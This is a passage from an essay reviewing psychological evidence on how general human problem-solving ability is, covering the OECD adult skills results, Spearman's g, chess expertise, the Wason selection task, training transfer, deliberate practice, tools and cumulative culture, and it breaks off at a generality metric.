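The broadest recent evidence comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The survey tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The sample represents 673 million people, according to the OECD's *Do adults have the skills they need to thrive* (2024). According to the OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, each person normally took two of three tests, which covered literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving. They worked alone on a tablet, with no time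 limit, while an interviewer stayed nearby.

The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* defines adaptive problem solving as reaching a goal in a changing situation when "a method for solution is not immediately available". In a published sample task, people use a map to plan how to drive a child to school by one deadline, buy groceries and get home by another. Then something blocks the plan and they have to find a new one. The OECD calls this ability a "capacity", but the test measures competence, because nobody teaches the test-takers anything before they answer.

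People and tasks share one scale, from 0 to 500. Someone whose score equals a task's difficulty has a 67% chance of getting it right. In an example from the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), a person who scores 300 in literacy has a 95% chance of success on a task of difficulty 250 and a 28% chance on one of difficulty 350, so people sometimes fail tasks below their score and succeed at tasks above it.

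The levels in the table, and the average share of adults at each, come from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. The lowest three rows describe actual tasks, and the other two summarise the OECD's general descriptions.

| Level | Score | Share of adults | What people at this level can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 326 or more | 5.0% | Work out what the problem is from a mass of information, and rethink it when something changes unexpectedly |
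| 3 | 276–325 | 27.3% | Pursue several goals at once, and predict how a changing situation will develop |
| 2 | 226–275 | 38.5% | Pick the one journey out of four that meets a list of requirements |
| 1 | 176–225 | 21.5% | Load three parcels onto a lorry so that they come off in the right order |
| Below 1 | under 176 | 7.7% | Return an online purchase by finding the page called "Returns" and pressing the only button on it |

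The average score is 251, in the middle of Level 2. The OECD's *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* lists the difficulty of all 65 problem-solving tasks. Of these, 47 are above 251, so an average adult has less than a two-in-three chance of solving each of those. But the designers needed tasks that would separate strong solvers from weak ones, so the list is not a fair sample of the problems people face in daily life. Difficulty also depends as much on the question as on the subject. The five tasks about planning a journey range from 239 (Level 2) to 338 (Level 4).

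Level 4 comes close to Simon's ill-structured problems, which people have to define before they can solve them. Only one adult in twenty is at that level, yet many people manage to arrange care for an elderly father or rescue a failing business. They may manage it badly, but they can also talk to a sister, take time to think and draw on thirty years of knowing their father, which the test doesn't allow.

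### How much a low score proves

In the notation for capacity, the OECD measured $S(p,b)$ for one budget $b$, a single sitting with no teaching or help. A person who succeeds has shown that she can solve the problem, but one who fails might still solve it with a different budget. Low scores therefore refute the claim that most adults can already solve problems like these, but not the claim that everyone has open-budget capacity for them.

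Schooling and background matter. People with at least one parent who has a degree or similar qualification score 42 points higher in problem solving than people whose parents did not finish upper secondary school. Finland and Japan average 276 and Chile averages 218, a gap of more than a whole level that would be hard to explain if the test measured only a fixed ability. Educated parents may pass on other advantages too, so we can't use these gaps to work out how much a year of school raises scores.

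Language barriers and unfamiliarity with computers can also make it harder to measure what adults can do. The OECD's results include people who answered only a short doorstep interview because of a language barrier. In the survey's first round, ten years earlier, the problem-solving test required basic computer skills. Between 8% and 57% of people, depending on the country, did not take it because they lacked those skills or were unfamiliar with the devices, which is partly why the OECD replaced it.

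The result had no consequences for the people who took part. The OECD asked them afterwards how hard they had tried compared with a test that mattered to them. It also advises caution with the Polish results because many people there had unusual patterns of answers.

How well people do arithmetic can depend greatly on the setting. In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann studied five children, aged 9 to 15, who sold coconuts and other goods in the Brazilian city of Recife. The researchers first posed as customers, and the children got 98% of the sums right. When the researchers later gave them the same kinds of sum as bare arithmetic, they got 37% right. One boy priced ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by starting from the price of three, which he knew was 105. He added 105 twice more to get 315 for nine, then added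 35 for the tenth to get 350. The study was small and involved only children, but it is a good reason not to treat a written test score as a measure of what someone can do at work.

These explanations account for only part of the poor results. Even in Japan, which has the smallest share of low scorers, 11% of adults are at Level 1 or below in problem solving. The tasks at the bottom of the scale are also very easy, and people had no time limit.

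### The g factor

Low scores tend to go together. On average 26% of adults are at Level 1 or below in literacy, 25% in numeracy and 29% in problem solving. If the three were unrelated, about 2% of adults would be at that level in all of them. In fact 18% are, according to *Do adults have the skills they need to thrive*. (Since each person took only two of the tests, this figure relies on a statistical estimate of the third.)

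The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed something similar in 1904, when he found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a single general factor, $g$, contributes to every score. In his model, a person's score on test $i$ is

$$z_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is how far she is above or below average on the test, $g$ is her position on the general factor, and $e_i$ is everything particular to that test. The number $\lambda_i$ is the test's *loading*, which measures how closely the scores follow $g$. If the particular parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is just the product of their loadings. (A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 when there is no such tendency.)

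Psychologists can therefore work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Suppose that vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with visual puzzles, and that arithmetic correlates 0.42 with the puzzles. Then the squared loading for vocabulary is

$$\frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64,$$

which makes the loading 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for the puzzles. A squared loading is the share of the differences between people on that test, measured as variance, that $g$ accounts for. The average here is (0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36) / 3, or about 50%. Real sets of tests typically give 40 to 50%. With more than three tests, no set of loadings is likely to fit all the correlations exactly, so psychologists look for the closest fit and often add narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, to account for the rest.

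The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that many unrelated abilities could produce the same correlations as one general ability. Imagine a hundred small abilities, with vocabulary drawing on a random 64 of them, arithmetic on 49 and the puzzles on 36. Vocabulary and arithmetic would share about 31 by chance, and their correlation would be about 31.4 / √(64 × 49), which is 0.56 again. The other two correlations would also be the same as before. Statistics on test scores alone therefore can't show whether the brain contains one general ability or many unrelated ones.

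Whatever causes it, $g$ ranks people against each other. If everyone lost twenty points on every test, the correlations and $g$ would stay the same, although everyone would be able to do less. A task that nobody can do, such as finding a moth by echolocation, has no effect on $g$ either, because everyone gets the same score and there are no differences to correlate. A strong $g$ factor is therefore compatible with large classes of problems that no person can solve. The century of evidence that Hernández-Orallo cites for general intelligence in people shows that the differences between them are fairly general, not that any of them could solve every problem in some wide class.

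### What nearly everyone can do

Test designers have no use for a question that every adult gets right, because it doesn't distinguish between people. They therefore leave out most of what adults do all day, and $g$ doesn't reflect it. This is a serious omission if we want to know how general an ordinary adult's abilities are.

Researchers have tried to count some of what an average adult can do. *How Many Faces Do People Know?* (Jenkins et al., 2018) estimated that its participants could recognise about 5,000 faces on average, though it tested only 25 people and their totals ranged from roughly 1,000 to 10,000. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert et al., 2016) estimated that an average 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words, not counting inflected forms. An average adult can probably also cross a busy road, carry soup without spilling it, tell from a friend's voice that something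 is wrong, and apologise effectively. People learn most of these skills from parents, friends and plenty of practice, with hardly any formal training.

A person at Level 1 in the OECD's test can usually do all of these things too, so the difference between Level 1 and Level 4 looks larger on the test than it would on a longer list that included them. These abilities are good evidence that an average adult's competence is very broad, even though any count of them is arbitrary. They show little about how well people solve problems unlike any they have practised.

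### Chess masters and random positions

Some adults are extraordinarily good at one thing, which can make their minds seem more powerful in general. A chess master can glance at a position and set it up again on another board from memory. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether this ability comes from an unusually good memory.

Chase and Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds at a time. When the positions came from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players could place only a few correctly.

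The master's memory was not much better than the beginner's, except for chess. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and could remember each as one thing. This supports Ruthenis's point that people work around the limits of working memory by chunking. But the chunks were made of chess pieces, took years to acquire, and didn't help even with a chessboard when the pieces were arranged senselessly.

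Three players is a very small sample. Fernand Gobet and Simon later pooled a number of similar experiments and found that strong players remember random positions slightly better than weak ones, probably because a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance. This advantage is small compared with the one on real positions. The results suggest that the beginner would have had to learn the patterns to become a strong player, not that she couldn't have become one.

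### Four cards and a beer

Logical reasoning should depend less on subject matter than memory does, since the same rules of inference apply to everything. In the 1960s, the English psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that casts doubt on whether people reason the same way about every subject.

There are four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up are E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other? The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule allows any letter to go with an even number. In a group of early experiments with 128 people, only five got it right. Most chose E and 4, or E alone.

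In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version of the Wason selection task about the drinking age, which was then 19. Each card stood for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides were "beer", "Coke", "16" and "22", and the students had to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether anyone was breaking the rule that beer drinkers must be over 19. The answer is to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Of 40 students, 29 got this right, but none solved a version with the same logical form that used letters and numbers.

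Psychologists disagree about the reason. Leda Cosmides (1989) found that most people succeeded even with unfamiliar rules about an invented tribe, as long as the rule was about who had earned a benefit. She argued that humans evolved a special ability to detect cheats. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) thought that people learn general patterns for reasoning about permission, and showed that a rule about unspecified actions and preconditions was also much easier than one about letters and numbers. If Cosmides is right, some of what looks like general reasoning is a specialised ability, as LeCun would expect, whereas Cheng and Holyoak's theory implies that people can develop such abilities from experience.

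The two versions may be different problems. In the bar, the students accept the rule and look for people who break it, whereas with the letters and numbers they have to decide whether the rule is true. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994) went further and defended the usual wrong answer. Someone who suspects that a wild mushroom makes people ill would be sensible to talk to people who have eaten it and people who are ill, but not to everyone who feels fine, because hardly any of them will have eaten it. Turning over E and 4 follows the same policy, which works well when the things in the rule are rare.

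I find this explanation of why people choose the 4 persuasive, but it doesn't change the score. Very few people apply the textbook rule to cards with no familiar meaning unless someone prompts them. Whether they could learn to do so is a separate question. Most readers can follow the explanation once they see it, although Wason reported that some of his participants kept defending their choice after he showed them a card that contradicted it.

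### Training that doesn't spread

Practising one demanding skill might make a person better at others, an effect called transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, between closely related subjects, from far transfer, between subjects with little in common. Studying algebra would produce near transfer if it improved a student's geometry, and far transfer if it improved her Chinese.

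Researchers have tested far transfer by training people in chess, music, video games or memory exercises, then comparing their reasoning, attention or school marks with those of a control group. People who know they are in training may try harder or expect to improve, so better experiments use an active control group, which spends the time on some other engaging activity. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found small to moderate effects from chess, music and memory training, but the effects were smaller in better-designed experiments.

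Sala, Gobet and their colleagues later combined 14 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier experiments. The data covered 21,968 participants and both near and far transfer. The table gives some of the figures for far transfer, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 would be slightly under two points on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points.

| Training | All experiments, uncorrected | Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | Samples behind the corrected figure |
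|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 | 27 |
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 | 34 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 | 17 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 3 |

Across all types of training, the average effect was 0.12 before correction and 0.00 after it. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, inflates the uncorrected average. Near transfer still appeared when training was compared with active control groups. The evidence on chess is limited because only three samples had a suitable control group.

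Gobet and Sala conclude that far-transfer effects do not exist. Their opponents include 48 cognitive training researchers who published a much more hopeful article in 2019. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which the benefit of training was the same whether the control group was active or passive, which suggests that placebo effects are not the whole explanation. But the same article describes the evidence for far transfer as practically non-existent.

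*An investigation of far and near transfer* cites a meta-analysis reporting that action video games "robustly" improve attention and spatial ability. In the paper's own experiment, people who trained on a visual game improved on three of six unrelated tests. The active control group improved just as much on the same three, so the experiment doesn't show that the game caused the gains.

This is consistent with the $g$ factor. People who score well on one test tend to score well on others, just as tall people tend to be better than average at both basketball and changing light bulbs, even though playing basketball doesn't make anyone better at changing light bulbs. Sala and Gobet note that chess masters are on average more intelligent than the general population, which could be because intelligent people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

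Most of the training was also fairly short, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of many years of education. They also don't show a limit on what a person can eventually learn. They suggest that learning a new skill takes about as much time and effort as it would have taken without learning unrelated ones first. Someone who could learn any of a thousand trades would still have to learn nearly every one separately, so she would have time for only a few.

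### How well people think they understand a zip

People are also poor judges of their own competence. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they tried to answer a question that required real understanding, such as how to pick the lock. Ratings rose again after participants read an expert's explanation and rated their new understanding of the device.

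People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. People were much better at judging whether they knew a set of facts, the plot of a film or a procedure like baking biscuits, so the illusion was not just general overconfidence.

The illusion gives some support to Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. It also weakens Ruthenis's appeal to introspection, since a feeling that we could model anything may be no more reliable than a feeling that we understand a lock. But people can understand locks and zips, and the participants seem to have understood them better after a page of explanation. The experiments exposed gaps in what people knew, which are very different from the cognitive closure McGinn has in mind.

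Part of Rozenblit and Keil's explanation is that we can often work out what a device does by looking at its parts, and we mistake what we could work out for what we already know. A woman who rates her understanding of zips at 5 may overestimate what she already knows but still be right about what she could explain after ten minutes with a zip in her hand.

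## How learning, tools and other people extend what a person can solve

A person who can't explain how a zip works can learn to by spending ten minutes with one. The claim that a human mind can specialise in any task relies on this kind of learning on a much larger scale. How much a person can learn depends on how long she practises, which tools she has and who helps her.

### What practice explains

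After more than 200 hours of practice, a college student in a classic experiment could repeat 79 random digits, up from about 7. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) mentions the experiment and gives the world record as 547 digits. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who helped run the experiment, went on to study musicians. In 1993 he and two colleagues argued that differences in skill, even among experts, come largely from differences in *deliberate practice*, which is structured work designed to improve performance. By the age of 20, the best violinists at a Berlin academy had practised alone for an average of more than 10,000 hours, compared with about 7,800 for the good ones and about 4,600 for the least accomplished. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised this finding as the 10,000-hour rule.

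A meta-analysis by Macnamara et al. (2014) tested the claim on 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The correlation between practice and performance was 0.38, after a later correction by the same researchers. Squaring it gives the share of the differences between people that practice accounts for, about 14%. The last column of the table translates these shares into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who practised more is the better performer. (The calculation assumes that practice and performance both follow bell curves.)

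| Field | Share of differences explained by practice | Chance that whoever practised more is better |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 66% |
| Music | 23% | 66% |
| Sports | 20% | 65% |
| Education | 5% | 57% |
| Professions | 1% | 53% |
| All fields | 14% | 62% |

The figure for professions comes from only 321 people, so it is weak evidence that practice hardly matters at work. The results also depended on how researchers measured practice. In the original analysis, it explained 20% of the differences in studies that interviewed people about their past, but only 5% in studies where people or computers kept a log. People who have done well may remember practising more than they did, although the studies with logs may have differed in other ways.

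Ericsson objected that most of the 88 studies hadn't measured deliberate practice at all, since the term properly refers to work that a skilled teacher sets for a particular student. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, kept only the studies that met their criteria, which left 14 in the main analysis. In these, practice explained 29% of the differences, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. Errors in measuring either quantity weaken the correlation between them, so the correction divides the observed correlation $r$ by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

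$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{a\,b}} = \frac{0.54}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.78, \qquad 0.78^2 \approx 0.61$$

Here $a$ is the reliability of the practice estimates and $b$ is the reliability of the performance scores, with 1 meaning no error. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of such estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. If both are 0.8, practice explains 46% instead of 61%. They also show that Ericsson had previously rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he used to cite in support of his theory. A later reply from his side, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, says that two of the critics had co-written an analysis in which practice-related variables accounted for over half of the differences in peak chess rating.

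The violin study did not fully replicate. In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) studied 39 violinists in Cleveland, grouped as best, good and less accomplished, using interviewers who didn't know which group each player was in. By the age of 18, the best players had practised alone for an average of 8,224 hours and the good ones for 9,844, a difference that could be due to chance. The less accomplished players had averaged 4,558. Practice time seems to distinguish serious musicians from less serious ones fairly well, but it seems to be a poor predictor of which serious musicians will become soloists.

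None of these percentages measures how much a person can learn. If every child practised the violin for an hour a day, practice would explain none of the differences between them, although none of them could play without it. The time people need to reach the same standard is more informative. Hambrick and colleagues cite a study of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, in which those who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. At twenty hours a week, that is about three years for the fastest and nearly 23 for the slowest. A working life of 45 years at forty hours a week contains 93,600 hours, which is enough for 31 skills at the fastest rate but not quite four at the slowest. The range leaves out everyone who practised but never became a master.

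### Knowledge, interest and lasting differences in ability

Deutsch attributes differences in what people understand to what they know and what interests them. On this view, the slow chess players may have lacked a good teacher or cared less about openings. Interest probably explains part of the variation, and it makes the practice figures harder to interpret, because people tend to give up what they do badly. Macnamara et al. quote the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who suggested for this reason that practice may be correlated with success partly because it is a sign of ability.

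Some differences between people last for decades. Ian Deary and colleagues (2000) gave 101 people aged 77 the same intelligence test they had taken in Scotland in 1932, when they were 11. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.63, even though these people had done different jobs and learned different things in the 66 years between the tests. Miriam Mosing and colleagues (2014) tested how well more than 10,000 Swedish twins could tell melodies, rhythms and pitches apart. When one identical twin had practised an instrument more than the other, the twin who had practised more did no better.

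Neither result refutes Deutsch by itself. A child who likes puzzles at 11 may still like them at 77, and telling pitches apart is only a small part of playing music. Ericsson and Harwell add that researchers have so far traced very little of the variation in expert performance to genes, apart from those that affect height and body size. But interest and knowledge seem unlikely to account for everything, especially in the twins, who shared a home as well as their genes.

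Deutsch's universality claim doesn't require differences in learning speed to disappear, since a slow learner could still learn the same skills eventually. But someone who needs eight times as long to learn each skill will learn far fewer in a lifetime, so lasting differences in speed affect what a person can solve.

### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the best human chess player alive is good only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They connect this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, like walking, are hard for computers, while some things people find hard, like chess, are easy for computers. Evolution equipped us very well for walking because our survival depended on it, whereas on their account chess feels like a great intellectual achievement mainly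 because we are bad at it.

They are right that Carlsen's play is shallow next to a computer's. But suppose he used a pencil to carry out the program of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and examined about 200 million positions a second. At the very optimistic rate of one position a second, Carlsen would need more than six years to do one second of Deep Blue's work. A move that took it three minutes would take him about 1,100 years, but it would be just as good. His defeats by computers are therefore almost no evidence about his open-budget capacity.

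Strong chess programs also contain knowledge that people lack. Lisa Schut, Hassabis and their colleagues extracted some of it from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and presented it as positions that illustrated an unfamiliar idea. Four leading grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions, and all four then did better on others of the same kind. The evidence is weak because the study had only four players and no control group, but it suggests that part of the machine's advantage is knowledge people could learn.

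Hassabis answered the chess argument by saying that people invented the game. But no single person invented the modern game. People in India were playing an ancestor of chess by about the seventh century, and the queen and bishop got their modern moves in Europe only in the fifteenth. Over those roughly eight hundred years, many players changed the rules, and the changes people liked survived. Modern jets, his other example, also took many thousands of people to create. Both examples are better evidence of what people can do together than of what one person's brain can do.

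Goldfeder and colleagues write that humans are "incapable of" superhuman chess. A person alone at the board cannot play at that level, but people wrote the programs that beat Carlsen.

### Pencils, computers and whose answer it is

Multiplying two six-digit numbers by long multiplication takes 36 single-digit multiplications, and hardly anyone can remember all the results long enough to add them up. Writing them down removes the need to remember them. A computer is faster, and it can keep working through cases long after a person would get bored.

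Tools also make long chains of reasoning more reliable. Suppose a clerk makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred. Her chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. If she writes down every step, does it twice and starts that step again whenever the two results differ, a mistake goes unnoticed only when she makes the same one both times, which happens at most about once in 10,000 steps. This checking roughly doubles the work, but it raises her chance of finishing correctly to about 90%.

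Philosophers disagree about whether the paper a person writes notes on is part of that person's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, as someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the address in the notebook is one of Otto's beliefs, because it plays the same role in his life as a memory would. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it.

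We can measure capacity without settling this, as long as we list the tools in the budget. $S(p,b)$ can be true when $b$ includes a computer and false when it doesn't. It is harder to divide the credit between the person and the tool. One way is to keep the tool the same and change the person. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a chess tournament in which teams could use any help they liked, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs' skill was in deciding which positions their programs should examine, and other people with the same programs did worse. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little, so the credit for the answer now goes to the program, regardless of who uses it.

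A similar test applies to Deutsch's premise that people can use computers to make up for a lack of speed or memory. A woman with a laptop that runs Levin's search has open-budget capacity for every problem whose answer a program can check, but so does anyone else with that laptop. She contributes the description of the problem, including the test for an answer. As long as her computers can't produce that description without a person, it makes sense to treat their answers as partly hers. If they could, adding a person would no longer extend the range of problems they could solve.

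### Toddlers and apes

People learn most of what they know about using a pencil or a computer from someone else. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) looked for the beginnings of such learning by giving the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

On tests about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing the right tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the apes only 33 to 36%. In one social test, an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube, and the children usually copied her while the apes usually tried something else. If people just had more all-purpose intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of test. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have special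 skills for learning from each other, and that the rest of our advantage comes from what these skills let us learn.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the comparison between toddlers and apes was unfair. The experimenters were human, so only the children were tested by their own species, and the children also had a parent in the room. These advantages could explain part of the children's lead on the social tests. They don't explain why the children had no clear lead over the chimpanzees on the physical tests, where the same advantages should have helped them. Older children would have been far ahead on every test, but they would also have had years of help from other people.

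### Manioc and the rolling wheel

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that the methods we learn from others are often better than any of us could devise alone. One of his main examples is bitter manioc, a root containing compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, but people who skip the other steps may poison themselves over several years. Most of the work would therefore seem useless to a sensible woman who tested the recipe by leaving out steps, and she would be safer copying her mother.

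In Henrich's theory, methods like this build up without anyone designing them. People copy those who seem successful, and some make changes, by accident or on purpose. Useful changes spread and accumulate over generations until the result is something no individual could have worked out in a lifetime. Researchers call this *cumulative culture*. A review of experiments, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, reports that cumulative culture is more likely where people can teach or talk to each other, and in groups that are larger or only partly connected.

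A group can also lose knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit of north-western Greenland. The survivors were presumably as intelligent as before, but they no longer knew how to build kayaks or make bows, and they went without both for decades although they badly needed them. They learned again after another group of Inuit arrived from around Baffin Island in the 1860s.

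Maxime Derex and colleagues tried to reproduce the process in a laboratory in Lille, where participants had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. Each person had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their results to the next person in a chain of five. The average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 146 for the fifth, when the maximum was about 154. After their attempts, participants predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The average score stayed at about four and a half out of ten from the first person to the fifth, so understanding of the wheel apparently did not improve along the chain.

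In other chains people could also pass on a written theory, but this did not make the wheels faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where its centre of mass is at the start. People who inherited a theory about only one of these factors tended to understand that one better and the other worse, probably because they stopped trying settings that would have taught them about the other.

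*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes two replications whose results differed from the original's. In the first, by François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon, people who worked with the wheel came to understand it better even without help from predecessors. Högberg and colleagues ran the second in Gothenburg with 90 participants. The written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels, but scores on the prediction test were related to neither. Högberg and colleagues think the test is at fault, because it asks people to compare finished wheels when they have been learning to build them.

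This criticism seriously weakens the claim that understanding stayed flat, but it does less to weaken the claim that understanding was unnecessary. Inheriting a fast wheel makes it easier to write a good theory, so the wheels may have improved before understanding did. All three experiments also used university students who moved sliders on a screen, most of whom had probably studied some physics at school, so evidence from outside the laboratory is more useful here. *Cultural evolution* (2021) reports a study of what Hadza hunters in Tanzania know about the mechanics of their bows, whose results suggest that sophisticated technology can develop without anybody understanding it completely.

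However, people can understand part of how a technique works. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people who had never made a basket planned and built one, which seems to require some idea of what will hold together. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* adds that copying works only while conditions stay the same. If the usual plant runs out, a cook can adapt her mother's recipe only if she knows why her mother soaked it. Cumulative culture explains how people came to have so many good solutions, but it explains much less about how a person solves a problem nobody has met before, which general intelligence is supposed to cover.

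### Special-purpose minds and general ones

A person still needs a brain that can absorb all this. Leda Cosmides, who proposed that people have a special ability to detect cheats, and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that such a brain must consist largely of specialised mechanisms, each of which evolved for one kind of problem. They gave several reasons. Success means different things in different problems, so a rule for choosing food is no use for choosing a mate. Some important effects, such as the harm that inbreeding does to descendants, appear too slowly for one person to discover. And a mind could not consider every possible action because there are far too many, which is the same difficulty that makes Levin's search impractical.

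There is good evidence that learning has built-in preferences. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats learned quickly, but only the connections that made sense for a rat. They gave rats sweet water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that later felt sick avoided the sweet taste but ignored the light and noise, whereas rats that got an electric shock did the opposite.

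Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) argued that many animals also have a general ability. In the studies they reviewed, mice that did well on one learning task tended to do well on others, as people do, and primate species that excelled at one kind of test excelled at most. They also suggested that learning from others helps a young animal develop general skills, which would connect their view with Herrmann's. The evidence from within species is mixed, since Herrmann and colleagues looked again at their chimpanzees in 2010 and found no single general factor. Many small abilities can also produce the same correlations as one general ability, as Thomson showed for people.

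The two sides are closer than they sound, because Cosmides and Tooby's arguments are strongest against the idea of a mind with no built-in assumptions, which hardly anybody now believes. A reader's comment on the forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests a compromise, that the nearest thing to general intelligence might be an ability to acquire skills by building new specialised abilities out of the ones a brain already has. Reading is a good example, because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for it. Yet brain scans show the same small region at work whether people read French or Chinese. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks that learning to read takes over part of the brain's equipment for recognising objects.

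If that is right, what people can learn depends on which problems they can turn into ones their brains already handle. Goldfeder and colleagues say that we adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Nobody evolved to read, solve differential equations or land an aeroplane, yet people learn to do all three. The claim is therefore true only if the range includes tasks to which we can adapt older abilities. It would then be much wider than the phrase suggests, and we could find its limits only by trying.

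### A person, a person with tools, or a society

The forum post argues that people with computers, and people in organisations, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, though institutions have blind spots of their own. It also contains a toy model that shows why other people don't always help. Give each mind a score for social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiply the three to get its power. A specialist with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. Suppose she joins another specialist, with 5, 100 and 5. If each could use the other's strength completely, they would have 100, 100 and 5, and a power of 50,000. If they understood each other so poorly that together they managed only 21, 21 and 5, their power would be 2,205, less than either had alone. (The post imagines two narrow intelligences joined in one brain, but the arithmetic is the same for colleagues.)

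A society whose members cooperate well can solve problems that none of them could solve alone. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and runs to well over 10,000 pages. Somebody understood each part, but the existence of the proof doesn't show that any one person could have found it in a lifetime, and the same is true of chess, kayaks and the 747.

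A society's capacity still depends on what its members are like. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. She learned to drink from a cup and obey dozens of spoken requests, but she never said a word. Living with people doesn't give a chimpanzee a human's capacity to solve problems, so individual humans must have something that lets them gain it this way. Deutsch would say this is the ability to create explanations, while Henrich would put more weight on our readiness to copy what we don't understand.

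Deutsch can still attribute the capacity to solve a wide range of problems to a single person if time is unlimited, since that person might rediscover everything, but within one lifetime the capacity belongs mainly to the person's society. A child born today could become a chemist in twenty years. An equally able child born in 1500 could not have done so, because nobody yet knew enough chemistry to teach her.

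## Measuring generality separately from skill

A student who gets 50% in an exam may have answered all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, or she may have revised only half the syllabus and answered every question on that half, however hard. Her mark doesn't show which, but we can tell the two cases apart by asking, as Hernández-Orallo does, whether an agent can solve a wide range of tasks up to a given difficulty. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) turned that question into two measures, called capability and generality.

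### Success plotted against difficulty

The method starts by giving every task a difficulty $h$, preferably based on the task itself, such as the size of a maze. For each difficulty, $\psi(h)$ is the share of tasks that the agent solves. Plotting $\psi$ against $h$ usually gives a curve that falls from left to right, and capability is the area under it:

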